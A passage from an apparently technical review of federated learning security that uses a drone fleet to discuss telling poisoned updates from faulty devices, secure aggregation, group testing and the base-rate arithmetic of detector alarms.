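$$P(\text{accuse}\mid\text{malicious}) - P(\text{accuse}\mid\text{faulty}) \le \Delta .$$

With $\Delta = 0.1$, a test that accuses 5% of faulty drones can catch at most 15% of the malicious ones. Small differences can add up over many rounds. If rounds were independent and each had a distance of 0.02, the distance over 50 rounds could be as large as $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 0.64. An attacker who adds a few false labels to the blurred images in every round therefore runs a growing risk of being caught.

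An attacker who imitates a fault perfectly can do no more damage to the model than the fault would. Supporters of worst-case defences and of quality weighting can both use this point, since the server can limit the two drones' influence in the same way. The operator still has a security problem, because the hijacker can change tactics later. Imitating a serious fault can also be an effective attack in itself, given the damage that three devices with artefacts did to the tissue classifier.

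Attackers can also imitate honest devices, but they must then hide the harm in small deviations. With 20% of devices malicious, Younesi and colleagues kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 88.6% when the attackers sent crude noise. Accuracy fell to 29.3% under "little is enough", the small coordinated shift, and to 71.5% under a new attack that mixes an honest update with a small, persistent push. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under the same three attacks was 86.3%, 22.6% and 51.1%.

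### What patterns across rounds, devices and classes can show

The imitation argument applies to attackers who are content to look like a faulty device. Many attackers have a more specific goal, and pursuing it can leave a pattern in their updates.

Small effects are easier to detect when they persist over many rounds. If a device adds the same push $a$ in every round and its updates otherwise vary at random by about $s$, the sum over $T$ rounds contains a push of $Ta$ and a random part of about $s\sqrt{T}$. A push one-fifth the size of the random part is hard to notice in one round, but after 100 rounds it is twice as large as the random part. MUD-HoG uses a long history for this reason. But a scratched lens also adds a steady push, and so does an honest drone that photographs only harbours, so persistence mainly rules out brief causes, such as a single bit flip. MUD-HoG also assumes that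 attackers act in every round, but an attacker can skip some.

Detection methods differ in how they interpret similarity between devices. *ASMR* treats it as a sign of honesty because it assumes that corrupted devices act independently. Gupta and colleagues, like Augello and colleagues, expect attackers with a common goal to resemble one another. Either assumption can be right for the fleet it describes, but an operator who chooses the wrong one will exclude the wrong devices. In the malware tests, an earlier defence called FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of devices with similar updates, performed worst when few labels were wrong and was competitive only when most were.

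An operator can learn more from similar deviations across drones by comparing them with flight records and maintenance logs, which may show that the drones flew through the same dust cloud or received the same software release. The deviations are harder to explain as an accident when the drones share no location, equipment or software, though an attacker could avoid that suspicion by choosing drones from one area.

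The strongest sign in an update that the corruption was deliberate is probably a focus on one class. Each class has its own row of weights in a classifier's last layer, and the gradient for that row is the class's prediction error times the image's features $h$. Changing the label from "truck" to "tree" therefore adds $h$ to the truck row's gradient, subtracts $h$ from the tree row's gradient and leaves the other rows' gradients unchanged. Blur changes the features and predictions, so it usually affects many rows.

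The server doesn't know what the gradient would have been with the right label, so it has to look for this paired shift across many updates. Even a clear paired shift doesn't prove an attack, because a volunteer may confuse two species or a labelling program may swap two category codes. An attacker who only wants to weaken the model can also avoid a paired shift by spreading false labels over all classes. Such patterns help an operator decide which drones to inspect first, using evidence from outside the updates such as attestation and self-tests.

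### When the server sees only the sum

All methods that compare updates require access to each individual update, which secure aggregation prevents. In a simple version, two drones agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it. If their updates are 1 and −50 and the number is 731, the server receives 732 and −781. The sum, −49, is correct, but neither message reveals which drone's update was −50. In larger groups, every pair of drones shares such a number.

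Kavuri and colleagues note that this privacy can hide malicious activity. Devices can still report losses and image summaries to the server separately, but these are the easiest signals for a hijacked device to falsify.

Some designs recover part of the information. Bhaskar and colleagues mention FedGT, which uses group testing to find malicious devices under secure aggregation. For example, nine drones could be arranged in a grid of three rows and three columns, with the server receiving one sum for each row and each column. If one drone is corrupted, one row and one column look wrong, and the corrupted drone is where they cross. If two drones in different rows and columns are corrupted, there are four suspects. Each drone also gives up some privacy, because a sum over three updates reveals more about each of them than a sum over nine.

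Another approach, which Kavuri and colleagues describe, is ELSA, which splits the information and the work between two servers and keeps updates private as long as the two don't collude. DiverseFL's protected enclave serves a similar purpose. At best, these designs give the server the information it would have without encryption, so it is still limited in how well it can tell a fault from an imitation of one.

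### Few attackers among many alarms

If attacks are rare, even a good detector mostly flags devices that nobody has attacked. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 devices, of which 50 are faulty and 5 are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of both kinds but wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. On average, it would flag about 71 devices, of which about 5 would be malicious.

| Condition | Devices | Flagged |
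|---|---|---|
| Sound | 945 | 18.9 |
| Faulty | 50 | 47.5 |
| Malicious | 5 | 4.75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 71.15 |

The detector flags about 71 devices, of which about 5 are malicious. An operator who treated every flag as an attack would be wrong 14 times out of 15. The flags are much more reliable as signs of corruption in general, since 73% of the flagged devices have something wrong with them.

Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The detector classifies 97.8% of devices correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 94.5%. Licciardi and colleagues make the same point and also report precision, the share of flagged devices that are corrupted. But precision depends on how common corruption is. Their precision of 98% came from a fleet in which 40% of devices were corrupted, and it implies that the detector flagged about 1.5% of the uncorrupted devices. With the same error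 rates and 55 corrupted devices in 1,000, precision would be about 78%.

A further test could try to pick out the attackers among the 71 flagged devices. If it correctly labelled 90% of the attackers and mislabelled 10% of the other devices as attackers, it would produce a list of about 11 devices, 4 of them malicious, which is short enough to inspect by hand. But if the attackers imitated faults perfectly, the test would label them as attackers at the same 10% rate as the other devices, and the list would contain seven devices, including an average of 0.5 attackers.

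Running the detector repeatedly can reduce false alarms or multiply them. If its errors were independent from round to round, 87% of uncorrupted devices would be flagged at least once in 100 rounds. Requiring three flags within five rounds would reduce false alarms to about one uncorrupted device in 13,000, while still catching nearly all devices with a lasting fault. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A drone over rare terrain looks unusual in every round, so it would reach three flags as quickly as an attacker.

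Whether the operator should exclude the 71 devices also depends on the aggregator. If, as before, keeping a device that isn't malicious gains 1 unit and keeping a malicious one loses 20, keeping all 71 would lose about 29 units overall, so excluding them would be better. If the aggregator capped each update and this reduced the loss from a malicious device to 4 units, keeping them all would gain about 47.
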